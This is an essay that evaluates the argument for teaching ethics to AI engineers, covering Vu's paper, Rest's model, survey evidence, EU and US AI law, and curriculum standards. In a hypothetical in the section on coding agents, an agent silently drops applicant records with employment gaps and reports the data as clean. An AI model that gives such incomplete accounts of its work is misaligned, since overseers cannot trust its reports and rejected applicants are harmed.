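# Ethics education for AI engineers: the "machine ethics crisis" argument, the teaching methods and the evidence

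## The "machine ethics crisis" and the terms of the debate

Ethics education for AI engineers teaches the people who design, train and release AI systems to recognise and deal with the moral questions in that work. It usually takes place within a university computer science degree. Supporters hope that engineers with this training will build systems that do less harm. Tai Vu, of Stanford University's computer science department, expressed this hope in a short paper, *Combating The Machine Ethics Crisis*, released in April 2020. Vu proposes that universities teach ethics inside the classes where students learn machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions.

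Vu's case begins with three systems. Amazon built a recruitment tool that reportedly marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out candidates from two women-only colleges. In Broward County, Florida, judges deciding on bail consulted COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, though the comparison depends on which kind of error one counts. Facebook's photo-tagging feature recognised faces in uploaded pictures. Vu objects that the company could use this to follow users' daily activities, and that a harasser could upload a picture of a target and let the site find and notify that person.

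Vu thinks legislation, the remedy many people would choose, would mostly fail. Few legislators have a technical background, which Vu illustrates with the questions members of the US Congress asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Machine learning includes more than thirty kinds of model, and Vu thinks they call for different policies. Congress moves so slowly that a law may be out of date by the time it passes, and strict limits on data would leave useful systems without enough training material. Vu also argues that because engineers "design, implement and execute the automated programs", a remedy that leaves them out does not address the root of the problem.

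Under Vu's plan, engineers would learn to build systems whose decisions they can explain, for instance by limiting the number of variables or using a decision tree, which a user can follow branch by branch. They would learn to check training data for bias. Vu's example is *Gender Shades*, an MIT Media Lab test of commercial face-analysis products, which found that 95.9% of the faces whose gender Face++ got wrong were women's. Engineers would also learn that people in different countries and cultures disagree about the values a design should serve. Vu presents six programmes as models.

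| Programme | University | What students do, in Vu's account |
|---|---|---|
| CS181: Computers, Ethics, and Public Policy | Stanford | Discuss cases in the roles of engineers, policy-makers, businesses and citizens; write software that takes fairness into account |
| CS122: Artificial Intelligence – Philosophy, Ethics, and Impact | Stanford | Apply ethical analysis to autonomous machines |
| CS21SI: AI for Social Good | Stanford | Learn basic machine learning, hear guest speakers, and program projects on social problems |
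| CS294: Fairness in Machine Learning | UC Berkeley | Use causal inference, measurement theory and sampling to get at the sources of bias |
| The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence | MIT | Study the Moral Machine, an online platform that collected public views on whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash |
| Embedded EthiCS | Harvard | Take short ethics modules inside their computer science courses |

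The table mixes two forms of teaching. A *stand-alone course* is a separate course devoted to ethics. An *embedded module* is one or a few sessions within a technical course that cover ethical questions raised by its content. For example, a class on classifiers might spend an afternoon on what the error rates mean for the people a classifier rejects. Vu argues for an "integrated approach" instead of required separate ethics courses, which science-minded students may find demanding and unappealing. Yet only the Harvard programme consists of embedded modules. CS181 is a whole course on ethics and policy, but Vu still counts it as integrated, apparently because it belongs to a computer science curriculum and sets programming work. A university that agreed with Vu would therefore still have to choose between the two forms.

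### What the crisis is supposed to be

Vu makes two separate complaints. The first is that AI develops at a pace that "policy-makers can hardly keep up with". The second is that engineers give ethics too little attention. Vu cites a 2016 survey in which roughly 12% of machine-learning engineers regarded ethics as important and 5% used ethical knowledge in their careers, though it is unclear how much weight that survey can carry. Vu adds that enrolment in introductory machine-learning courses was five times as high in 2017 as in 2012, so far more people now miss whatever those courses leave out.

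Vu does not argue the popular version of the crisis, which is that companies deploy AI systems faster than the designers can reason about them. Vu comes closest when discussing commercial pressure, arguing that engineers who have never studied biased data, and whose industries want insights quickly, will probably feed raw datasets straight into their systems. Even there, haste does harm because the engineers are ignorant of the problem, and Vu expects ethical knowledge to help them withstand the pressure.

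Someone deciding whether to pay for a course should care which claim is true. A course addresses the cause if engineers overlook ethical questions because nobody taught them to look. But if they see the questions and have to release the product before they can address them, the remedy lies with whoever sets the schedule, since a course wouldn't change the release date. Slow legislatures are a reason to look for alternatives to legislation, but those could be outside audits or professional licensing as well as education.

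### Two senses of "machine ethics"

The phrase "machine ethics" in Vu's title already had a settled meaning. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, divide AI ethics into two branches. By far the larger branch deals with how human developers should behave so that robots and AI systems do less harm. The smaller, which its practitioners call machine ethics, deals with how the machines themselves can behave ethically. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, likewise describe the field's central task as designing and building a machine that could act ethically on its own. They searched for systems with some sensitivity to ethical considerations written into them and found 48.

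Vu uses "machine ethics crisis" to mean the ethical problems that machine learning causes, and proposes teaching ethics to the people who make the machines. The proposal therefore belongs to the larger branch. Vu asks what the engineers of Amazon's hiring tool should have known before they trained it, whereas a researcher in machine ethics, as the field uses the term, might ask how to give the tool a representation of fairness to use when it ranks applicants.

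The philosopher James Moor's scale, which Tolmeijer and colleagues set out, makes the distance clearer. Ethical-impact agents, at the bottom, affect people without containing any ethics, like an assembly-line robot that takes over a worker's job. Implicit ethical agents, such as an aircraft's autopilot, contain no ethics as such, but their designers had to think about safety. Explicit ethical agents use moral premises to make decisions. Full ethical agents can make moral judgements and justify them, and for now only humans qualify. Vu's three examples all appear to be ethical-impact agents. If the plan worked, better-taught engineers would mostly produce implicit ethical agents, whereas machine ethicists in the usual sense mainly want explicit ones.

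The two projects overlap. Vu suggests that students could use the public preferences from the Moral Machine as "building blocks" for their algorithms, and a student who programmed a car to weigh lives that way would be doing machine ethics as the field defines it. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, machine ethicists who wrote with Poulsen and colleagues, want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who design and build it. That gives designers a reason to learn some ethics, whichever kind of machine they build.

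### Rest's four components of moral conduct

"Teaching ethics" to an engineer could mean several things, and much of the literature on professional education distinguishes them using terms from the psychologist James Rest. In 1983, Rest proposed that a moral act depends on at least four distinct processes in the person who performs it. Bebeau (2008) explains these processes in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, drawing on long experience of teaching ethics to dental students. To illustrate them, suppose an engineer is preparing training data for a program that will rank job applicants, and finds that nine in ten of the past hires in the records are men.

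*Moral sensitivity* is noticing that a situation raises an ethical question. The engineer may see the imbalance in these records only as a statistical problem that could lower the accuracy score, or may notice that a program trained on them could rank women lower and that the women it turns away are unlikely to find out why. Bebeau's definition also includes knowing what else one could do, tracing how each option would affect the people concerned, and knowing which of the profession's rules apply. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) asks instructors to design exercises that help students see the moral dimension of their own technical work.

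*Moral judgement* is reasoning about which of the available actions is right. The engineer could give the women's records more weight, delay the project to gather better data, warn the client about the program's limits, or decline to continue. Each option has drawbacks. For example, gathering data takes time that the client has paid for, and reweighting requires a difficult decision about what proportion would be fair. People can fail at moral judgement without realising it because, as Rest observed, anyone can construct elaborate arguments that they find persuasive themselves. The engineer might reason that the records simply describe the past, and that a human recruiter makes the final decision anyway.

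*Moral motivation* is putting moral values ahead of the other things one wants. An engineer can conclude that a project should be delayed and still care more about a bonus, or about sparing the team embarrassment. Bebeau includes professional identity here, meaning how far someone has made the profession's principles their own.

The next requirement is *the character to act*, which includes persistence, courage and considerable practical skill. Garcia, Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making*, list weakness of will, lack of time and anxiety among the obstacles to acting. The engineer might mention the skew at a meeting, hear that the launch is on Friday, and let it go. Raising a concern clumsily can do as much harm as being too timid to pursue it. Bebeau warns that a novice who has never practised confronting a colleague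 is likely to sound accusatory, and an engineer who starts by blaming the person who assembled the data may never get to discuss the data. Pappas and Berne, in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development* (2026), think that junior engineers who keep quiet usually know what they ought to say, but not how to say it without putting themselves at risk.

The processes are listed in order for convenience, but Bebeau insists that they interact and that a person may start with any of them. Our engineer might delete a suspicious column on instinct and work out the reason afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt goes further and argues that people often act on intuition and then reason to persuade others. If he is right, a teacher should be cautious about treating a well-argued essay as a sign of what the student would do.

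### Success at one component, failure at the next

Rest regarded all four processes as necessary, so a person strong in three of them can still fail. Being good at one also seems to be a poor predictor of being good at the others. Bebeau reports that Di You compared 120 dental students' scores on separate measures of the four processes. The correlations ranged from 0.004 to 0.26, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Imprecise tests would also lower the correlations, and dental students are not engineers, but these results give little reason to assume that improving one process improves the others.

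Bebeau also examined 41 dental practitioners whom a licensing board had referred for ethics instruction, and 38 of them fell short on at least one component. The board had disciplined eight of the practitioners for doing specialist work below a specialist's standard. All eight had acceptable scores for sensitivity, the ability to recognise an ethical issue, but low scores for judgement, the ability to reason about it. Measures of moral judgement also explain only roughly 10 to 15% of the variation in observed moral behaviour, according to reviews that Pappas and Berne cite.

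A course can therefore do what its teacher intended without affecting students' conduct. Students might learn to spot skewed data in any example the instructor gives them, but not how to choose among the remedies. Or they might analyse the remedies very well, yet say nothing when they encounter the problem two years later. Teachers also have some incentive to stop early. *A Holistic Approach to Quantum Ethics Education* (2023) attributes the traditional focus on moral judgement to its being the easiest component to influence and measure. Pappas and Berne see a similar pattern in engineering, where they say curricula have made real progress on awareness and reasoning but much less on intent and action.

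Rest's scheme also shows how the rival accounts of the crisis differ. Vu's inattentive engineers lack sensitivity, or motivation if they notice a problem and do not care. Designers who cannot keep up with the release schedule may have both, and Garcia and colleagues treat lack of time as an obstacle to acting. Vu's hopes for ethics courses involve all four components but do not distinguish between them. If courses like Berkeley's spread, Vu writes, students will develop a penchant for preparing data carefully and "machine neutrality is guaranteed". But a graduate of such a course who opens the skewed hiring records still has to care about them more than about Friday's launch, and then has to persuade a manager.

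## Testing the argument's premises

Vu does not number the steps of the argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. AI systems already do serious harm.
2. Law comes too late to prevent the harm, and lawmakers do not understand the technology well enough to regulate it.
3. Engineers decide how AI systems behave.
4. Engineers currently give ethics little weight.
5. If universities teach engineers ethics, the engineers will build different and less harmful systems.

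Vu concludes that universities should teach ethics inside AI classes, and that this is a better remedy than regulation. This conclusion depends on some steps more than others. If Vu is wrong about law, the teaching may still be worth paying for, though it would no longer be the obvious first choice. If engineers don't decide how systems behave, or if teaching doesn't change what they build, the course won't lead to better systems, whatever else students gain from it. Step 5 is an empirical claim, and testing it requires comparing what engineers build with and without the teaching.

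### Which harms could an engineer have prevented?

Vu's examples of harm vary in strength. ProPublica found its disparity in scores for real defendants. Vu describes what the Amazon tool did to résumés but not how many applicants lost a job because of it. The Facebook harasser is hypothetical. The *Gender Shades* figure Vu quotes for Face++, that women made up 95.9% of its errors, means less than it seems to because it doesn't show how often the product fails on women's faces, which is what matters to them. A product that got only 49 faces wrong out of a million would have the same figure if 47 of them were women's. Vu gives no error rates.

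Still, step 1 is hard to deny in 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main AI law, lists nine practices the law bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces, and "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent. The law treats other uses as high-risk, such as credit scores that decide who gets a loan and software that sorts job applications.

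But the argument applies only to harms that engineers would have prevented if they had known more ethics. A hiring tool that learns from skewed records is a good example, since its designers may not have noticed the skew. A nudifier app, however, does what its makers intended, and they presumably know whom it hurts. In Rest's terms they lack motivation, so a course that trains people to notice problems would not change what they do. Step 1 therefore supports ethics teaching mainly for harms that somebody overlooked.

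### Has the law come too late?

Vu wrote in April 2020, the year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so there is now some evidence on the forecast.

The EU's rules for hiring tools support Vu's argument. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, the Commission proposed the law in 2021 and the EU published the final version in July 2024. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. If the new date holds, the rules for tools like Amazon's will start more than seven and a half years after Vu's paper. The technology also changed while legislators worked on the law, so the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to add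 a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs.

Critics of the Omnibus do not think the extra time will help much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only gained time. Raposo's main complaint is that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, which is close to Vu's other worry, that strict rules will hold back useful systems.

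Yet the same legislators moved quickly on nudifier apps, partly because they could amend an existing statute. The Commission's November 2025 draft of the Omnibus did not mention the apps. The law firm Cuatrecasas' briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says that the Council proposed a ban in March 2026 and the Parliament proposed an equivalent one. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about nine months after the Council's proposal.

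Vu's complaint was about the US Congress, but the American laws below are state laws. The Paypers, a trade news site, describes the New York and California laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Main duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans nine practices; sets rules for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models | In stages, from February 2025 to August 2028 |
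| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, with annual revenue above $500 million, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |

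The state laws show that legislatures can act on AI within a few years. They do not help much with Vu's own examples, because they impose duties on only a handful of very large developers. They would not cover a county that buys a bail-scoring program or a small firm that sells hiring software.

Vu doesn't consider how long education takes to have an effect. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2020 and took a new ethics module would have graduated in 2024 and started in a junior post. Engineers already working in 2020 would have learned nothing from the module. Education could still have affected hiring tools about three years before the AI Act, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than Vu suggests.

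### Do lawmakers need to understand the models?

In pointing to more than thirty kinds of model, Vu assumes that a law has to regulate models by how they work inside. The AI Act instead sorts most systems by use. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk whether it uses a decision tree or a neural network, so legislators need to understand what rejection means for an applicant and can leave the mathematics to specialists.

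In Europe the specialists sit on two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which write technical standards. A company that follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the law. Much of the delay arose in writing these standards. The Commission asked for them in May 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. So Vu was right that expertise would be a bottleneck, but the technical experts were late, not the politicians.

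Vu's own text also weakens the claim. Vu first argues that lawmakers cannot write workable rules because they lack the mathematics, but later rejects teaching them about machine learning, partly on the ground that they need only the rationale behind a system's decisions, not the formulas. If so, their weak mathematics should not stop them from legislating.

A worse problem is that Vu expects engineers to supply the rationale by explaining their models to government, but describes deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, as a black box "even for capable software engineers and computer scientists". An ethics course will not enable engineers to explain to Congress how a model works if they cannot see that themselves.

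The best defence of Vu's argument is that engineers do not always need to see inside a model. They can choose a simpler one, as Vu recommends, or test a complicated one by its results, for instance by counting how often it rejects men and women with similar records. I think this is a good defence, but it helps regulators just as much.

ProPublica and *Gender Shades* both found their disparities by examining the systems' outputs. The European Commission gives opacity as a reason for rules, because it is hard to tell whether a decision was unfair when nobody can find out why a system turned an applicant down.

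### Are education and law rivals?

Vu presents law and ethics education as alternatives, but the case for teaching engineers to explain their models rests partly on a law that was already in force, the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR). Vu read it as giving people a right to an explanation so demanding that deep learning "cannot be put into practice". That was wrong, since the AI Act has a chapter on large language models, which are deep-learning systems. But if Vu had been right, the GDPR would have addressed the problem before engineers did and given them a reason to take the class.

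Law can also require education directly. Article 4 of the AI Act obliges companies that provide or use AI systems to support their staff's "AI literacy". The Omnibus softened this duty. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a German learning platform, explains that companies must still take measures but need not guarantee that each person reaches a given level. AI literacy is not the same as ethics, so a company could probably comply with a session on using its tools safely. Still, the duty gives employers a reason to pay for some teaching.

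Engineers sometimes need legal permission to apply what they learned in class. Vu says students can often detect bias with simple statistics. But to check whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, an engineer needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, and EU law restricts the use of such sensitive data. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, notes that the Omnibus adds a legal basis for using this data to detect bias.

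Later advocates of ethics teaching seem more comfortable with this. Jumadinova (2025), in *Society Needs Higher Education to Train Ethical Technologists*, wants computing students to learn the GDPR as part of their course. Jumadinova's department at Allegheny College in the United States has added ethics activities to every computing course it runs. Howard, in *How to teach ethics to the next generation of AI builders*, proposes that employers make continuing ethics education a condition of employment, much as doctors and nurses must keep studying to practise. This would also reach engineers who graduated too early for Vu's plan.

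### Who decides when an agent writes the code?

Even in 2020, engineers did not decide everything about their systems. Managers and clients had a large say in what they built. Vu also notes that many practitioners fed their data into off-the-shelf open-source libraries without paying attention to how the libraries worked.

They now delegate far more. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy, as common in software engineering.

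Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clean ten years of hiring records and train a program to rank applicants. The agent drops every record with a gap in the employment history, because gaps make the data awkward to use. If more women than men took career breaks, the program learns from even fewer women. In 2020 the engineer would have written the line that dropped those records and might have stopped to think about it, but in 2026 the engineer may see only a short summary that describes the data as clean.

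People still decide whether to build the tool, what counts as a good applicant, which records the agent may use, what tests the program has to pass and whether to release it. *Why Teaching Ethics to AI Practitioners is Important* (Goldsmith and Burton, 2017) distinguishes the decisions that AI systems make from practitioners' personal decisions, such as whether to sign a public letter against autonomous weapons. Practitioners still make those personal decisions when they use coding agents. So step 3 still holds, but engineers now influence a system less through the code they write and more through what they ask for and accept. Some of the people directing agents may not be engineers, and a course for computer science students won't reach a product manager who can direct an agent without knowing how to program.

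Agents have also created a new place to make ethical choices, the file of standing instructions for the agent that developers can keep alongside a project's code. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* examines how developers write values into such files, and *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) deals with AI ethics principles in the same kind of instructions. In the hiring example, the engineer could tell the agent never to delete records without reporting how many men and women it removed. That one sentence covers every later task if the agent complies, but the engineer may be worse off for having trusted the agent if it doesn't.

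These works are about software development, not teaching, but they suggest what a course might now need. Cheong and colleagues draw seven research questions from the philosophical literature, including how far developers rely on agents and who is responsible for the code that agents write. A student who has only corrected bias in hand-written code has practised for a shrinking part of the job. Agents also complicate grading. If a student's agent adds a fairness check without being asked, a grader can learn about the agent from the finished program but little about the student.

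### The survey behind the 12% figure

Vu's claim that 12% of machine-learning engineers regard ethics as important and 5% use it is based on a survey that Michael Wollowski and colleagues published in 2016. To find out what an introductory AI course should cover, they sent one questionnaire to people who taught AI and another to people who used it. Neither questionnaire asked whether ethics was important.

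Thirty-one practitioners from industry, government and academia replied. The researchers had reached them through personal contacts and the mailing lists of AI associations and education groups. Only 52% mentioned machine learning among the techniques they used at work, so "machine-learning engineers" is not an accurate description of the group.

The 12% comes from a question that asked respondents to list, in order of importance, the topics and techniques that an introductory AI course should cover. The researchers sorted the free-text answers into categories. Knowledge representation and reasoning was the most common at 82%, followed by machine learning at 55%. Before counting, the researchers discarded five answers that named too many topics for one course and some that they could not classify. That leaves at most 26 people, and 12% of 26 is about three. The five overlong lists may also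 have included ethics. In fairness to Vu, the researchers themselves wrote that 12% saw ethics as important.

The 5% figure is even less reliable. It appears to come from a question about which AI topics or techniques respondents used in their work. The researchers give no number for ethics in their text, so Vu presumably read it off a bar chart. Five per cent of 31 people is one or two. An engineer who worried about biased data every day could truthfully have answered "search and neural networks", because ethics is not a technique.

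The survey shows only that about three volunteers, out of 26 at most, put ethics on a list of topics for a first AI course. The instructors' answers fit Vu's complaint no better. Of the 37 who gave usable answers, 41% covered ethics and social issues in their AI class, though that could mean a single lecture. The most common obstacle to adding any topic was lack of time, which 69% mentioned.

Other surveys give a very different impression, largely because they asked different questions. In 2017 the company CrowdFlower asked data scientists which of several things might be ethical issues in AI, and 63% chose human bias programmed into machine learning, according to ADTmag's *Data Scientists Worry About Human Bias in Machine Learning, AI-Based Warfare* (2017). Choosing an item from a list takes no effort, so this probably overstates concern about as much as the 12% understates it. IEEE Computer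 Society reports that a survey of 211 software companies found some awareness of the need for ethical standards, but not enough.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that few students were learning the subject when Vu wrote. The software firm Anaconda surveyed 2,360 data science students, academics and professionals. According to The Next Web's *Study* (2020), 18% of the students said they were learning about AI ethics and 15% of the instructors said they were teaching it. Those figures are six years old, and they describe what universities offered rather than what engineers cared about. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) points to a different gap, a lack of comprehensive guidelines and of tools for putting ethical solutions into practice. Engineers who lack these may care about ethics but not know how to apply it in their work. A course could help them, but it would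 have to teach methods rather than try to persuade them that ethics matters.

### Why no course can guarantee neutrality

Vu's most ambitious claim is that machine neutrality "is guaranteed" once courses like Berkeley's spread. Even a perfectly taught engineer could not guarantee it, because reasonable definitions of neutrality conflict. An imaginary score that predicts reoffending in two groups of 100 defendants can illustrate the conflict.

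| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

The score flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a flag is equally likely to be correct in both. Yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the score makes mistakes, no engineer can equalise all three percentages across the groups. Much of the argument over COMPAS is about which percentage should count. A good course can teach students to calculate all three and to say which one they gave up, but it cannot make the choice neutral. Vu partly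 concedes this elsewhere by arguing that engineers must learn how moral preferences differ between countries.

Vu could take a better position from Goldsmith and Burton, who use three ethical theories to work through the decision whether to sign the weapons letter. Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone it affects, deontology by whether it follows moral rules, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses and forms. The theories do not settle whether to sign. A deontologist who starts from "do not kill" will probably sign, but one who thinks that a just war must spare civilians and that military AI would help to do so may refuse. On this account, practitioners can use the theories to see what their own values imply and to reconsider them. That is a sensible aim for a course, and the arithmetic in the table does not undermine it.

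Goldsmith and Burton's paper is an essay, with no student participants and no measurements, so it is not evidence that such a course works, though Vu uses it as evidence. Vu writes that research "demonstrates" that knowing diverse viewpoints enables practitioners to reach a more ethically comprehensive position. Goldsmith and Burton say this only of utilitarian thought, and they write that it "can enable" such a position.

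The modest version of the argument also makes step 5 harder to test. Goldsmith and Burton imagine a practitioner who worries about privacy but takes a job at a company whose devices collect extensive data on users, because the job is a chance to build in protections. A colleague who had never thought about privacy might take the same job. To find out whether the teaching worked, a researcher would have to look at what each of them built.

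## Choosing the aims and the form of the teaching

Before a department chooses between a course and a module, it has to decide what its students should be able to do by the end of the teaching. Departments often leave this vague. In *What do we teach to engineering students*, the philosophers Avigail Ferdman and Emanuele Ratti looked for in-depth discussion of learning goals for ethics courses and found only loose references to general-purpose lists of objectives such as remembering, understanding and applying.

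### Four possible aims

Noticing ethical questions is the most modest aim. Rea, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Cultivating Ethical Engineers in the Age of AI and Robotics*, argue that problems at work are messier than classroom cases and come without clear hints about which ethical tool to use. They want students to see the ethical side of decisions that look purely technical. For example, an engineer who drops job applicants' records because they have gaps may see this only as data cleaning. Technical courses are full of such decisions, so teachers already have the material. But the disciplined dentists in Bebeau's study noticed problems well enough and reasoned about them badly, so noticing can't be the only aim.

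A more traditional aim is to teach students to reason with ethical theories. A student who knows several theories may notice considerations that others miss, and can explain a conclusion to someone who disagrees with it. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a discouraging study in which Hedayati-Mehdiabadi gave hypothetical dilemmas to students on a computing ethics course. Few mentioned the theories they had encountered, or seemed to apply them. Studying the theories may still have improved their reasoning, since people can weigh consequences without mentioning utilitarianism. Rea and colleagues have a deeper worry, that applying theories to hypothetical cases can separate ethics from real engineering in students' minds and so make them less likely to act ethically.

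Teachers can also try to change students' attitudes to design. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues describe a programme at Northeastern University that does this in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. Many of their students think that technology is a neutral tool, so any blame belongs to the user. Some expect a compliance team to handle ethics later, and some assume that the law settles what is right. Others are techno-solutionists, who expect better technology to fix the problems that earlier technology caused. A student who holds one of these beliefs has little reason to begin an ethical analysis, even if they could do it well. A student who gives up the belief may still build the same system.

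The most demanding aim is preparing people to object and act. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates about their job searches. All came from institutions that taught some AI ethics, yet many justified applying to companies whose activities they objected to. Earlier, David Widder and colleagues had found that engineers who spotted a problem often lacked the power to fix it. Their concerns were typically about how people would use the technology, which they had little influence over. A course with this aim would need to have students practise raising a concern, and teach them who can delay a release and what happens to people who refuse to work on one. Such a course still couldn't ensure that employers act on those concerns.

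The aim that should come first depends on what a department thinks is going wrong. More practice at noticing problems will not help graduates who see skewed data and keep quiet. One or two class sessions cannot cover all four aims, and Ferdman and Ratti accept a similar limit. They want students to form lasting habits of ethical thought, but for a short module they settle for teaching students to see technical objects from more than one perspective. They also suggest judging a course by its planned activities instead of its list of topics. By that test, a course meant to prepare students to raise objections has to include practice in doing so.

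### What CS2023 and ABET require

CS2023 is the current version of the recommended undergraduate computer science curriculum that the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the AAAI publish about once a decade. Universities are not required to follow it. It divides computer science into seventeen areas, one of which is Society, Ethics, and the Profession. This area gets 18 of the 270 "CS Core" hours, which cover what every graduate must know (ACM, 2024). That is about 7% of the core, and more than operating systems (8) and security (6) combined. The curriculum lists another 14 hours for programmes that choose to cover ethics in depth.

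ACM's *SEP CS Core*, a list of required ethics topics, includes the social effects of AI, ethical theories and decision-making, and how to avoid fallacies in argument. According to *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations* (2024), each of the other sixteen areas in the CS2023 guidelines has its own ethics unit. A department that followed the guidelines closely therefore could not confine ethics to one course. ACM's *SEP* (2022), a draft of the guidelines, suggested that the best arrangement was perhaps one required course, with further material in technical courses.

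ABET, the body that accredits computing degrees in the United States, has more power but asks for less detail. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* require graduates to be able to recognise their professional responsibilities and make informed decisions at work based on legal and ethical principles. They don't prescribe a course. Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'*, trace this to a change in 1997, when ABET began to emphasise what students learn over what universities teach. They also quote an older version of the requirement that named diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility alongside law and ethics, so departments shouldn't copy the wording from older papers.

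ABET's sentence covers noticing and judging but not objecting, so a programme could keep its accreditation without teaching students how to raise a concern.

The rules may soon change. CSAB, which works with ABET on computing, reports that ABET's computing commission opened proposed changes to the general criteria for a year of comment in July 2026, with a final decision due in autumn 2027. ABET's *Proposed Changes* also include draft criteria for AI and machine learning degrees, which ABET released for comment in October 2025. Weichert and colleagues would like ABET to consider a specific requirement for ethics, like the one it already has for algorithms.

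### Four forms of teaching

| Form | Staff it needs | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone course | A lecturer who can teach ethics for a whole term, plus assistants if the class is large | Every student if the degree requires it, otherwise those who choose it |
| Embedded modules | An ethics specialist who works with each technical lecturer, and someone to coordinate | Everyone in the host courses, including students who would never choose ethics |
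| Ethics taught by the technical lecturer throughout | The existing lecturers, with some training and materials | In principle everyone, in practice the students of willing lecturers |
| Joint course run by several departments | Two or more lecturers and an agreement between their departments | Usually those who choose it, possibly including students of law or social science |

A stand-alone course gives students time to learn a theory, hear the objections to it and come back to it a month later with a harder case. Vu fairly credits such courses with letting students meet knowledgeable experts and learn ethical reasoning from the ground up. But Vu expects science-minded students to dislike them, and quotes an article by S. H. Unger on how overworked students skip classes when they think they can get away with it. The article is an odd source for this objection, because its title, *How best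 to inject ethics into an engineering curriculum with a required course*, suggests that Unger wanted a required course.

Rea and colleagues make the better argument that students may conclude ethics is not "real" engineering when a university teaches it separately from the technical curriculum. Education researchers call such unspoken lessons a hidden curriculum. One of the team had interviewed 18 engineering undergraduates. All agreed that engineers must think about the social side of their work, but most did not regard ethics as a notable part of their education. One student worried that more compulsory ethics would cut into learning the major.

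A required course can also become too large for its original teaching method. Georgia Tech's *Surveys Show High Demand for Ethics in Computer Science Programs* reports that the university once taught its required course in small sections that suited discussion. As enrolment grew, the course became a large lecture with smaller classes run by teaching assistants.

Embedded modules are supposed to make students habitually expect ethical questions by presenting each one alongside the technique that raises it, in one course after another. Vu likes the gradual pace and points out that computer science courses hold far more students than small ethics classes do. Vu also sees avoiding the "wordy textbooks" of philosophy as an advantage, though students lose some of the depth that a separate course offers. Embedded teaching fails when nobody coordinates it, because two modules may repeat the same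 material or a single session may be the only mention of ethics in the degree.

Technical lecturers who teach ethics themselves also set an example. Vu expects students to copy a professor who uses moral reasoning to improve an algorithm. IT Brew's *Why prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024) reports that Kumar, who co-chaired the CS2023 steering committee, wants students to confront ethics in every class. For example, a database lecturer would discuss data privacy and security. Jumadinova's department at Allegheny College builds ethics into its classes through labs and assignments as well as discussions.

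Many lecturers, however, think ethics belongs in someone else's course. Smith, Payne and colleagues surveyed nearly 140 computing educators for *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (2022), and 93% agreed that students gain from discussing ethics in class. Yet 51% also agreed that some computing topics have no ethical component, and 23% thought students need basic computing skills before they can think about ethical issues. The researchers mentioned ethics when recruiting, so lecturers with no interest in it probably did not reply. If every lecturer leaves ethics to another course, students may graduate without studying it. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026), a review of 955 AI-related syllabuses from leading American universities, found AI ethics in only 83 of them.

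A joint course addresses the separation between disciplines. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, write that engineering students learn to build AI, social science students to assess it and law students to govern it, with very little contact between the three groups. In a joint course, students hear the disciplines disagree and have to answer an objection from outside their own. At Stanford, staff from philosophy, political science and computer science have designed one together. At the Colorado School of Mines, Tom Williams, a computer scientist, and Qin Zhu, who studies engineering ethics, created and taught a course called Robot Ethics.

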